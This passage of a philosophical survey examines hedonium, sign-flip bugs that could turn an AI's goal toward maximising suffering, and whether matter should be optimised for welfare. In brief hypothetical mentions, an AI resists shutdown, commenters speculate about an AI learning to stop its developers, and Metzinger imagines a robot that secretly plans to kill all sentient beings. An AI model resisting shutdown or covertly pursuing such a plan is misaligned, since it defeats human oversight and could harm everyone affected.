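Yudkowsky prefers that early AI systems not represent the worst states. He has in mind an AI that carries out limited tasks and avoids side effects unless its operators have approved them. It would avoid terrible side effects without containing any description of what makes them terrible. Reversing its goal, or deleting parts of the goal and then reversing it, would therefore not single out any state worse than a universe full of paperclips.

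The same idea applies to an AI that learns from examples. The people labelling outcomes could give "dead" and "worse than dead" the same label, "bad", so that the AI never learns to tell them apart. He therefore argues that an early AI should not try to learn human values in full, because the information needed to identify the best outcomes would also identify the worst.

One reader of the article objected that such an AI would be indifferent between human extinction and something worse, and that it would refuse to help a severely ill person who was begging to die.

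For hedonium, the equivalent is a score that can't go below zero. The program gives zero to every design that isn't clearly blissful, whether it is painful, neutral or empty. Tomasik relies on the same idea in his half-joke on Reducing Suffering that "positive utilitarianism" is safest under a sign flip. On LessWrong, one commenter argued that a reversed AI of this kind would settle for paperclips, because a universe without people contains no human happiness. Another replied that paperclips are far below zero by human standards, since everyone would be dead, but conceded that this is a matter of definition and that designers could put the bottom of the scale at paperclips.

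If a bug reversed a score with a floor, all the designs at zero would tie for best. A program that chose among them at random would get, on average, the average valence of designs that aren't blissful. That might still be unpleasant if Gwern is right that bad states are more common, but it would be far better than the most painful design. Breaking ties in favour of empty space would remove the remaining danger, unless the same bug reversed that rule too.

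However, the floor protects against sign errors by scoring agony the same as feeling nothing, which makes a wrong theory more dangerous. Suppose one design has a 90 percent chance of bliss and a 10 percent chance of agony, and another has a 90 percent chance of the same bliss and a 10 percent chance of feeling nothing. If bliss scores 1 and the other outcomes score 0, both designs have an expected score of 0.9, so the program doesn't favor the safer one.

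Stuart Armstrong suggested a goal that would lead to a good outcome whether an AI maximised or minimised it. In his simplest version, which Baumann quotes, one excellent outcome scores 1, another excellent outcome scores −1, and everything else scores 0. Under certain assumptions about which gambles between outcomes are available, an AI that maximises this score produces the first outcome and one that minimises it produces the second.

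Armstrong also gave a more practical version. Let $X$ be a trivial feature that the AI can set to 1 or −1, such as the position of a switch, and let $U$ be a score between 0 and 1. The AI's goal is the product $X \cdot U$. If the AI maximises this product, it sets $X$ to 1 and makes $U$ as high as possible, for a product of 1. If it minimises the product, it sets $X$ to −1 and still makes $U$ as high as possible, for a product of −1.

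This works only if $U$ can't go below zero. If $U$ ran from −1 for agony to 1 for bliss, agony with the switch at −1 would score 1, the same as bliss with the switch at 1. The AI would then have no reason to prefer bliss, even if nothing had gone wrong. Even with that fixed, a bug inside $U$ could still defeat the design, for instance by reversing the measure of valence.

### Would anyone notice a reversed sign?

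The GPT-2 bug prompted a 2020 discussion on LessWrong, *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, about whether developers would catch such an error in a far more powerful system. One commenter estimated a chance of under one in a million that a reversed AI, trained from scratch, would kill everyone before anyone noticed. The commenter thought it would most likely fail to learn anything, as had happened many times in their own work. If it did start behaving badly, the commenter expected the developers to turn it off before it learned enough to stop them.

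Another commenter lowered their estimate from about one in 3,000 to about one in 30,000, citing grossly negligent developers and unexpectedly fast learning as ways the first argument could fail. Tomasik's threshold for a goal that counts only suffering was one in a million, so the two commenters' estimates fall roughly on either side of it.

The more optimistic commenter thought this sort of bug seemed possible only if an AI already knew a great deal about the world and developers then inserted a goal that it interpreted literally. The commenter doubted that anyone would build AI that way. But GPT-2 had learned to write before OpenAI's researchers gave it a reward, and developers still usually teach a model about the world before they shape its behaviour, though they shape it by training and not by inserting a literal formula.

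Participants in a related discussion worried more about errors after deployment. Gwern gave the example of a programmer who changes the meaning of a database setting without updating all the software that reads it, so a system that is still learning starts making its target as bad as possible. When others answered that careful developers would use automatic checks, someone replied that many organisations have both, and that disasters happen when all of them fail at once. Another commenter thought most misplaced signs would either disable an AI or leave it filling the universe with something as pointless as paperclips. For example, reversing a bonus for exploration would make it avoid trying anything new.

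OpenAI's researchers noticed their bug because anyone can recognise obscene text. A search for bliss with its sign reversed would produce a circuit diagram or a crystal structure, and a design that causes pain might look no different from one that causes pleasure.

### Minds with nothing below zero

Another approach is to build minds that have no bad states. Pearce (2017), in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, proposes using genetic engineering to give people and animals lives driven by "gradients" of bliss. Some moments would be better than others, but none would fall below "hedonic zero", his term for the zero point. As evidence that this could work, he points to the small minority of people who are exceptionally happy by temperament and still respond sensibly to events.

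David Pearce advocates bliss that varies in response to events. He contrasts this with constant electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, which feels the same whatever happens and so destroys the mind's sensitivity to its surroundings. In his essay on utilitronium, he suggests that even the low points of a redesigned mind could be better than the best human experiences. He was still calling for "information-sensitive gradients of superhuman bliss" in a 2025 interview on his website, HedWeb.

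Tomasik raised the zero-point problem for this proposal in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014). As with the three levers, adding a constant can make every reward positive without changing behaviour. He suggested that the zero might lie where someone would be indifferent between an experience and no experience. In a later essay on Reducing Suffering, he gives an example that makes this test hard to extend to other minds. An AI that wanted as few paperclips as possible would resist being switched off even in a galaxy full of paperclips, because it could not remove any while off. Its resistance would therefore not show whether its existence was good.

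The same essay quotes Len Schubert, who tried to imagine a robot that learns only from pleasure. If the robot enjoys caring for an injured leg, it will try to get injured, and if it enjoys having just avoided injury, it will seek out danger. Schubert also considers moving the whole scale up so that even an injury feels mildly good. If the robot still yells for help and struggles to get its leg repaired, he doubts that the pain has gone.

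Tomasik agrees, because he thinks feelings depend on what a system does, not on the numbers its programmer uses. He guesses that any functioning civilisation will need some systems that respond to bad news much as animals in pain do, although happier temperaments could greatly reduce suffering.

Schubert's argument has much less force against hedonium, because a passive unit has no limbs to protect and doesn't need anything that makes it struggle. If Carruthers is right that separate brain networks handle good and bad feelings, a builder could copy only the positive network, and a damaged unit would feel less pleasure or none.

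Tomasik suggests that brains might have evolved separate systems for good and bad outcomes because neurons can't fire at a negative rate. A single system would waste energy by needing a high resting rate, so that it could signal bad outcomes by firing less. A digital learner can store positive and negative values in the same variable, so its builder has no separate negative system to leave out.

Some theories of valence imply that the gradients themselves would cause suffering. If feeling is prediction error, a fall from extraordinary to ordinary bliss is a disappointment and feels bad. Tomasik also considers a Buddhist-inspired view that an agent suffers whenever it craves a change in its state. On that view, a mind driven by a gradient to seek something better would suffer until it reached the top, so constant bliss would be safer.

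*Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* proposes changing the agent's sense of self instead.

That 2020 paper starts from the idea that an agent suffers from a negative reward when it identifies only with the part of itself that chooses actions. Its more radical option is to switch off the agent's model of itself and restore it only for hard or dangerous decisions. Between those decisions, the agent would be a zombie and could not suffer. Doing this to hedonium might also remove the bliss, if pleasure too needs a self to feel it.

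### What ordinary checks catch

Engineers already have ways to prevent reversed signs. In the usual computer format for decimal numbers, one bit stores the sign, so flipping that bit turns 1 into −1. Error-correcting memory, one of Tomasik's remedies for SignFlip, stores extra bits that let the machine find and repair such a flip.

The table shows which errors each check would catch in a project to build bliss. The entries are inferences.

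| Check | Flipped bit | Misplaced minus sign in the code | Faulty or worn unit | Wrong theory of valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent teams | Yes, if they use separate machines | Yes | No | No, if they share the theory |
| Small trials with instruments | Yes, if the instruments run separate code | Yes, on the same condition | Only in the units tested | No, if the theory says what to measure |
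| Subjects who can report | Yes | Yes | Only in the units that report | Yes, if the reports are accurate |

Suppose each of three teams has a 1 percent chance of getting the sign wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all three make this error, and so agree on the wrong answer, is one in a million. But if they all rely on the same theory of valence, and it has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, the chance of failure is about one in five, and adding a fourth team would not change that.

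Subjects' reports can show that a theory is false because people can describe what they feel without knowing the theory. Bejjani's patient could tell her doctors about her despair, whatever they had expected the current to do. A cautious builder could put a volunteer's brain into the supposedly blissful state, let the volunteer recover, and ask what it was like. Identical copies would help, since one accurate report would apply to every undamaged unit of the same design.

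But a brain that can report is far from the trimmed structure the builder wants. The builder could remove parts in stages and ask the subject again after each stage, until it could no longer answer. After that, the builder would have only theory to go on, and might remove something like the rat's ventral pallidum, without which sugar becomes disgusting.

An AI's reports about its own states are weaker evidence than a person's. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) asks how researchers could rule out that an AI without valenced states has merely learned from its training data to answer as if it had them. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) argues that researchers can look for functional valence, meaning states that play the role of pleasure or pain in a system's behaviour, without first settling whether the system is conscious. That might reveal a reversed sign in an AI that acts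 on its states, but not in a silent lattice, which has no behaviour to examine.

### Learning to recognise pain

To make sure that a design isn't painful, a builder needs a way to recognise pain in unfamiliar matter. Someone could also use a good detector to make pain, by searching for the designs it flags instead of avoiding them. Another reader of Yudkowsky's article saw this problem in his proposal to leave out the worst states. The reader argued that value is mostly comparative, so anyone who learns that people value being free of pain has to compare that state with being in pain. The reader asked whether the AI should avoid producing this information, or produce it and be unable to store it. Nobody answered on the page.

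Developing the detector could also cause harm, because researchers would need examples of suffering to test it on. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* raises the ethical problem of testing for negative valence without causing it. Patients and animals already in pain could supply some examples, but only from brains, which are very different from the lattices and trimmed programs that the builder most needs to test.

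Yudkowsky's single label suggests a compromise in which the detector answers only yes or no, rejecting every design that might be unpleasant without recording how unpleasant it would be. A search that reversed the detector's answer would find rejected designs but couldn't tell which was worst, so its result would be about as bad as the average reject. The protection would be limited, because most detectors measure something and compare it with a cutoff. Anyone who could change the cutoff could run the test at a hundred settings and recover the full ranking from mild discomfort to agony.

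## Should anyone optimise matter for welfare while these errors are possible?

Someone can accept that a region built for bliss might feel nothing, or might suffer, and still think it worth building. The decision depends on how likely each outcome is, how bad a failure would be, and what would otherwise happen to the matter. Calculations can't settle the question because nobody knows the inputs, but they can show which disagreements change the answer.

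### A rule for idle matter

Take matter that would otherwise lie idle, and assume with Shulman that a joule can produce as much bliss as pain. Let $b$ be the chance that the region turns out blissful and $s$ the chance that it suffers. Otherwise it feels nothing. Let $w$ be the moral weight of suffering against an equal amount of happiness, and let $k$ be the suffering that a failed design produces as a share of the most that the same energy could produce. If full bliss counts as 1, the expected value of building is $b - swk$, so building is worthwhile when

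$$b > s \times w \times k$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.3 and $s$ is 0.1, which leaves a 0.6 chance of a null outcome. These values are invented, like the others in the calculations that follow.

| Weight of suffering, $w$ | Density of failure, $k$ | $s \times w \times k$ | Expected value | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | +0.2 | Yes |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | −0.7 | No |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | +0.29 | Yes |

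A classical utilitarian would build even if a failure were as bad as dolorium, because bliss is three times as likely as failure. Someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of bliss would refuse that gamble, but would accept it if the suffering were only 1 percent as dense. The break-even weight on suffering is $b/(sk)$, where $b$ and $s$ are the probabilities of bliss and suffering, and $k$ is the density of the suffering relative to dolorium. This weight is 3 when $k$ is 1 and 300 when $k$ is 0.01. So people with very different moral views could agree to build if they all expected accidental suffering to be much less dense than dolorium.

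A real project could fail in several ways, so the builder would calculate $s \times k$ for each and add the results. In the earlier example that combined by-product suffering with a rare sign error, the total is 0.00102. With $b$ at 0.3, anyone who weighs suffering less than about 294 times as heavily as happiness would build. If the builder could rule out the sign error, that limit would rise to 15,000.

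Doubt about whether the hardware is conscious doesn't change the result of this comparison. If there is only an even chance that it can feel anything, $b$ and $s$ both halve, so their ratio stays the same.

### How much should suffering weigh?

Saying that suffering weighs ten times as much as equal happiness requires a non-moral way to judge the two equal, such as how intense they feel. If a person instead calls a pain and a pleasure equal whenever they would accept the pain to get the pleasure, the weight $w$ is 1 by definition, and their extra concern for suffering becomes a belief that a joule produces more pain than pleasure. Both methods should give the same answer if the concern is counted only once.

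Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, gives a reason for a high $w$. Suffering includes a strong wish for the present state to end, which he calls "urgency of change", while most happiness includes no comparable wish to be happier still. He thinks this is why helping someone in pain seems more urgent than cheering up someone already content. This fits human experience well, but it doesn't give a value for $w$, and it may not hold for engineered pleasure. On Barlassina and Hayward's theory, a pleasant experience contains the message "more of me!", and an engineer might make that message as urgent as the wish for pain to end. Metzinger might answer that such a state would be craving, and so another kind of suffering.

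The weight given to suffering relative to bliss may also depend on the amount of each. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, examines views on which the value of good things has an upper limit while bad things can always get worse. Suppose one region of bliss already reaches the limit, and $k$ and $w$ are both 1. One region is then worth 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2. If the builder fills three regions with the same design, the bliss is still worth 0.3 but the expected suffering triples to 0.3, so the total is zero. With ten regions the total is −0.7. A builder with this view would fill only one region.

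### When people could live there instead

Matter within reach of a civilisation rarely has no other use. Let $f$ be the value of the flourishing ordinary lives that the region could support, as a share of full bliss. The rule becomes

$$b > f + s \times w \times k$$

With $f$ at 0.25, the classical utilitarian in the first row of the table no longer builds, because the project is worth only 0.2. The person in the third row still does, at 0.29. Doubt about consciousness now matters too, because a null outcome means losing the lives that people would have lived there. If the hardware has an even chance of feeling nothing regardless of its design, the third project is worth 0.145 and also falls below $f$. If people already live there, the builder would have to kill or remove them, which many moral views forbid regardless of the expected value.

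For a hedonist, $f$ is probably tiny. If a successful design gave a million times as much pleasure per joule as human brains do, $f$ would be about one in a million and the bar would hardly move. Work by Metzinger and his colleagues is weak evidence that $f$ could be even lower. They had philosophy students in Mainz carry phones that vibrated ten times a day for a week, and asked whether they would take the moment just before each signal into an eternal afterlife made of replayed moments. The students chose about 31 percent of the moments, and 28 percent when asked instead whether they would relive the moment in this life. Metzinger says the data are not significant and the sample is not representative, and some students protested that most of the rejected moments were merely neutral.

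People who value other things besides pleasure would put $f$ much higher. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the main theories of wellbeing give similar advice today, because money, health and education serve nearly all of them. Once engineers can design minds, the theories favour different futures. If only experience matters, a future full of rich human lives wastes resources that could have run "happiness machines". A theory that also values knowledge, friendship and autonomy implies that a future full of those machines loses almost everything worth having. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* argues similarly that pleasure is a useful proxy for happy lives only until technology can produce the pleasure without anything like a happy life.

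A pluralist, who thinks pleasure is one good among several, might value a region of stripped-down bliss at a hundredth of what a hedonist would. The chance of success is then worth only 0.003. But few people think agony needs friendship or knowledge to be bad, so the pluralist still counts a failure in full. With $s$ at 0.1 and $w$ at 1, even idle matter is worth using only if $k$ is below 0.03, the same threshold as for a hedonist with a $w$ of 100.

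### What does waiting cost?

A builder could also leave the matter alone until someone knows more. Suppose a delay costs a fraction $d$ of the resources and would reveal how the design will turn out. After the delay, the builder goes ahead only if the answer is bliss, so waiting is worth $(1-d)b$. Building at once is worth $b - swk$. Waiting is better when

$$s \times w \times k > d \times b$$

If $b = 0.3$, $s = 0.1$, and $w = k = 1$, the builder should wait unless the delay would lose more than a third of the resources.

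Bostrom (2003) concluded that a utilitarian should care much more about safety than speed, even though he estimated that each second's delay in colonising the local supercluster of galaxies forfeits the potential for about 10²⁹ human lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of millions of years loses only a small share of the total. He judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, estimates that about one part in five billion is lost each year as galaxies recede out of reach.

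The table uses Ord's rate for the first two rows and invented risks for the others.

| What the delay costs | $d$ | Wait if $k$ exceeds ($w = 1$) | Wait if $k$ exceeds ($w = 10$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A century of receding galaxies | 0.00000002 | 0.00000006 | 0.000000006 |
| A million years of receding galaxies | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.00006 |
| A 1 percent chance of never getting to build | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
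| A 10 percent chance of never getting to build | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Waiting a century loses so little value that even a classical utilitarian who expects very dilute suffering should wait. Even if researchers had only a 1 percent chance of settling the question in that time, and the builder otherwise went ahead as planned, waiting would still be better for any $k$ above about six millionths.

The lower rows give the main reasons for haste. A civilisation might destroy itself while it deliberates, or people who care nothing for bliss might take control of the resources. At Ord's rate, a 1 percent chance of losing the opportunity is as great an expected loss as 50 million years of galaxies receding out of reach. A builder who fears this, and who expects failed designs to suffer only slightly, has some reason to hurry. But a civilisation could claim distant matter early, which would stop most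 of the loss, and decide later what to make of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that early settlement also carries moral risks, because whoever arrives first might keep the resources for good.

Bostrom adds that speed matters more to utilitarians who care only about people who exist or will exist anyway, since people alive now have to survive long enough to enjoy the results. This supports rapid medical progress but gives little support to making hedonium. On such a view, nobody loses anything if a blissful unit never exists, but a unit that exists and suffers has grounds for complaint.

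Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. Waiting has option value here because a builder can't recover the energy or undo the suffering afterwards. For the person in the second row of the first table, building now is worth −0.7 and never building is worth 0, but waiting for the truth is worth 0.3 if the delay loses a negligible amount of value. So people who would refuse the project today also have a lot to gain from learning more. If ordinary lives could use the region, the gain is somewhat smaller, at 0.225 when $f$ is 0.25, because the region would have been worth something anyway.

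Waiting has this value only if the information might arrive and might change the decision, and it is less valuable if the builder can reverse course. Someone who runs a small patch and can switch it off risks only the suffering that occurs before anyone notices the problem, though in a silent lattice nobody may ever notice. Self-copying probes that spread at close to the speed of light would be much harder to stop, since a stop signal would take an extremely long time to reach them, if it ever did.

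### Betting on several theories at once

A builder who won't wait could divide the region among designs based on rival theories of valence. Suppose there are four theories, with chances of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of being the right one, and each design is blissful if its own theory is right and feels nothing otherwise. If the whole region uses the design based on the most likely theory, the expected bliss is 0.4 of the maximum, with a 60 percent chance of none. Giving each design a quarter of the region lowers the expected bliss to 0.25 but makes it certain that a quarter of the region is blissful.

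Anyone who cares only about the expected total of bliss should back the most likely theory. Someone who is averse to risk may prefer to divide the region among the theories. For example, if the builder values the region by the square root of the bliss in it, backing the most likely theory is worth 0.4, dividing the region evenly is worth 0.5, and dividing it in proportion to each theory's chance of being right is worth about 0.54. All of this assumes that one of the four theories is right.

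The same split looks much worse if the wrong designs suffer. Three quarters of the region would certainly be in pain, whereas using only the favourite design would leave a 40 percent chance of no pain at all. Splitting therefore suits a builder who fears missing out on bliss, but not one who fears causing any suffering.

How people add up goods and bads also affects the answer. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two kinds of view on which value has a limit. The first subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the limit. It can tolerate a great deal of suffering, but it has the odd consequence that a million happy galaxies and a million miserable ones cancel out, and adding one more happy star system makes the whole future mostly great.

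The second kind of view applies separate limits to goods and bads before combining them. If one happy star system brings the good more than halfway to its limit, one miserable star system does the same for the bad. One miserable system among all the stars within reach would then be enough to stop the future from being mostly great. On this view, dividing a galaxy among four theories, three of which produce pain, would be one of the worst plans available.

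### When the moral theory is itself in doubt

Builders may be unsure about $w$, and averaging over the possible values doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a builder has 90 percent credence that $w$ is 1 and 10 percent credence that it is 1,000. The average is about 101. With $b$ at 0.3, $s$ at 0.1 and $k$ at 1, the expected suffering counts for about 10, so the builder should refuse.

That average assumes that the two views agree about how good bliss is and disagree about how bad suffering is. The builder could equally assume that they agree about how bad suffering is, and that the second view values bliss at only a thousandth of what the first does. Bliss then has an average weight of 0.9 against suffering's 1, so the effective $w$ is 1.1 and the builder should go ahead. The two calculations use the same credences and views, and differ only in the choice of a common unit.

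Moorhouse and MacAskill show the same effect with three utilitarian views, each given one-third credence. One sets no limit on value, one limits it in both directions, and one limits only how good things can get. They compare a cautious plan that has a 90 percent chance of a pleasant future confined to the solar system with an ambitious plan that has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future and a 10 percent chance of a dystopia.

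If the distance between extinction and the best feasible future is set equal on all three views, the cautious plan is easily the better one and the ambitious plan is far worse than extinction, mostly because the worst feasible future has a value of −10,000 on the view with no limit on the bad side. If each view is given the same statistical spread of values, the cautious plan is only slightly better. A third method compares the views two at a time, using something they have in common, such as the badness of suffering. On this method the ambitious plan is better by a wide margin.

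Moorhouse and MacAskill think, with good reason, that it is implausible to fix the scale by the best feasible future. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. On hearing this, someone using the method to choose between options of a known size would have had to cut the influence of the unlimited view to less than a billionth of what it had been. But Moorhouse and MacAskill don't draw a strong conclusion about which method is right. This is discouraging for a builder, because even a perfect theory of valence would leave the answer depending on a choice of units that nobody knows how to make.

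### Metzinger's moratorium

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that evolution has already caused one explosion of suffering on Earth and that people should not risk a second. He calls the creation of conscious experience on artificial hardware "synthetic phenomenology". He had already put the idea of a ban to politicians in *Should we fear* (2018).

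Metzinger argues that nobody should risk increasing the total suffering in the universe without very good reasons, least of all if the increase could be dramatic and irrevocable. In his view, artificial consciousness carries this risk, and nobody can calculate it because there is no good theory of consciousness, or of suffering on unfamiliar hardware. He concludes that anyone who wants to avoid increasing suffering should first help to reduce this ignorance. He would let the ban end early or run longer, depending on what researchers found.

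He openly gives suffering priority over happiness, but a ban on building hedonium at scale doesn't need that premise. At Ord's rate, waiting until 2050 would lose about five billionths of the reachable resources, so a classical utilitarian could accept the ban too. Mlsbt (2021), in *The problem of artificial suffering*, an EA Forum summary of the paper, likewise says that the argument holds on most broadly consequentialist theories.

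The case for banning research is weaker, because waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. The 2026 illusionist proposal ends with researchers running small models of pleasure, which the ban would presumably forbid. Without such tests, someone building in 2050 might know little more than someone building today. Metzinger does want research on suffering, mostly grounded in neuroscience, though he accepts that this research, like a pain detector, could itself cause suffering or help people who want to cause it. He also expects commercial pressure against a ban, because companies might find that machines that suffer learn faster.

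Metzinger first proposes four conditions that he thinks any suffering system must meet. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that the pain seems to be its own. It must have states with negative valence. And it must be unable to recognise that its own processing has constructed its experience, so that it can't gain any distance from the pain. He holds that the system cannot suffer if an engineer blocks any one of these conditions.

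A hedonium builder might respond to Metzinger's conditions for suffering by making blissful units with no self-model. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether a system could keep the useful function of pain without the suffering, but a passive unit doesn't need that function. Leaving out the self-model protects the units only if Metzinger is right that suffering requires one. If a raw pain can hurt without seeming to belong to anyone, they could still suffer. He calls the conditions a first working concept and asks other researchers to criticise it.

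*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects the proposal as Metzinger formulated it, arguing that it rests on a category error. Critics who doubt that machines can feel may well think the ban unnecessary. Someone who wants to build hedonium can't object on those grounds, because the project makes sense only if artificial matter can have experiences.

### Time to reflect or time to experiment?

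Ord proposes a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, takes its time to decide what it wants from the future. *For A Deep Reflection* summarises it as a long collective planning process that should come before anyone transforms the universe on a galactic scale.

Moorhouse and MacAskill make much of the case for caution, though they write about the future in general. They argue that one moral mistake could destroy most of the value of an otherwise excellent future, and that the people living in it might never notice. Their examples include a wrong view of wellbeing, a wrong trade-off between happiness and suffering, and a future of identical, perfectly optimised lives when diversity matters.

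In one simple model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03, and only about one product in a thousand exceeds 0.48. Hedonium fits this model well because it needs the right theories of consciousness, valence and what is worth having, along with correct engineering. However, the model leaves out outcomes with negative value, which a builder has to worry about most.

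For someone who values each part of the universe separately, so that twice the resources can do twice the good, the best use of matter may be far better than nearly every other use. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that it might be a planet with a long history, or a brief, simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Such a person has the strongest reason to want hedonium and also the strongest reason to get its design right, because a merely pleasant design could miss most of the possible value. Even so, according to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one could still be wonderful by today's standards.

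Reflection can go wrong too. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that the first generation able to settle these questions might lock in its unreflective values, and that a society obsessed with avoiding moral error could become overbearing and stifle the freedom it needs to improve. MacAskill therefore recommends aiming for what he calls viatopia, rather than any particular ideal, for now. The *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes viatopia as a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. Forethought published his essay of that name in January 2026.

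A long reflection might help people agree about the value of ordinary lives and about $w$, since neuroscience can't show how many happy minds make up for one in agony. It would not tell them whether a lattice feels anything, because only evidence about minds can improve $b$ and $s$. Philosophy and experiment are therefore partly complementary, and the main dispute is about which experiments to allow in the meantime. Studies of volunteers and patients, who can say what they feel, look much safer than running unfamiliar designs that can't.

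### Refusing on principle

Some people would reject the project whatever the research showed. If no amount of bliss can make up for extreme suffering, $w$ has no finite value for agony, and any chance of agony rules the project out. On this view, the intensity of suffering in a failed region matters more than the total. Bliss might justify an immense number of mild discomforts, but not one unit in torment.

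This view comes partly from the thought that one being's happiness can't compensate another for suffering. A person may accept a painful operation for their own later health, but in a divided region the units in pain would get nothing from the units in bliss. In *Underappreciated consequentialist reasons to avoid consuming animal products*, Vinding questions the idea of a "net positive" in this kind of case, where people claim that some beings' happiness outweighs the extreme suffering of others. Defenders of hedonium can reply that most people routinely accept such trades. For example, they accept the building of motorways, knowing that some strangers will die in agony on them so that others can travel faster.

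The principle behind refusing to make hedonium also seems to forbid having children, because every human birth carries some chance of extreme suffering. Metzinger notes that a negative utilitarian could conclude that the best policy is to kill all sentient beings painlessly, and he imagines a benevolent robot that secretly prepares to do so for ethical reasons. A more moderate position respects everyone who already exists but opposes creating new beings who could suffer.

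He observes that many people who would never apply this principle to humans feel drawn to it for machines. He asks readers to imagine sitting on an ethics committee that must choose which experiences the first conscious machines will have, knowing that some will be bad. Many people, he thinks, would rather not start. There is a reasonable basis for treating the two cases differently. Parents have long experience of how human lives tend to go, and a person in pain can usually ask for help, while a builder of hedonium has no such experience and the units could not ask for help. But this argument rests on ignorance and helplessness, so a refusal based on it would weaken as knowledge improved, unlike a refusal based on the principle.

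The pluralist's objection leaves more room for agreement. In the discussion of *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*, one participant who wanted to fill the universe with art, culture and diverse conscious beings objected to converting 99.9999 percent of it into hedonium, but not to others doing so with their own share, or to trades that increased bliss with little loss to other goals. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) suggests that such trades could let a minority who care about the good get much of what they value, though threats and extortion could cancel or reverse the gains.

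An agreement of this kind would satisfy the pluralist, who mainly wants to keep some matter for other purposes, but not someone who refuses to optimise because of the possible suffering, since suffering is just as bad when it happens in the builder's own share.
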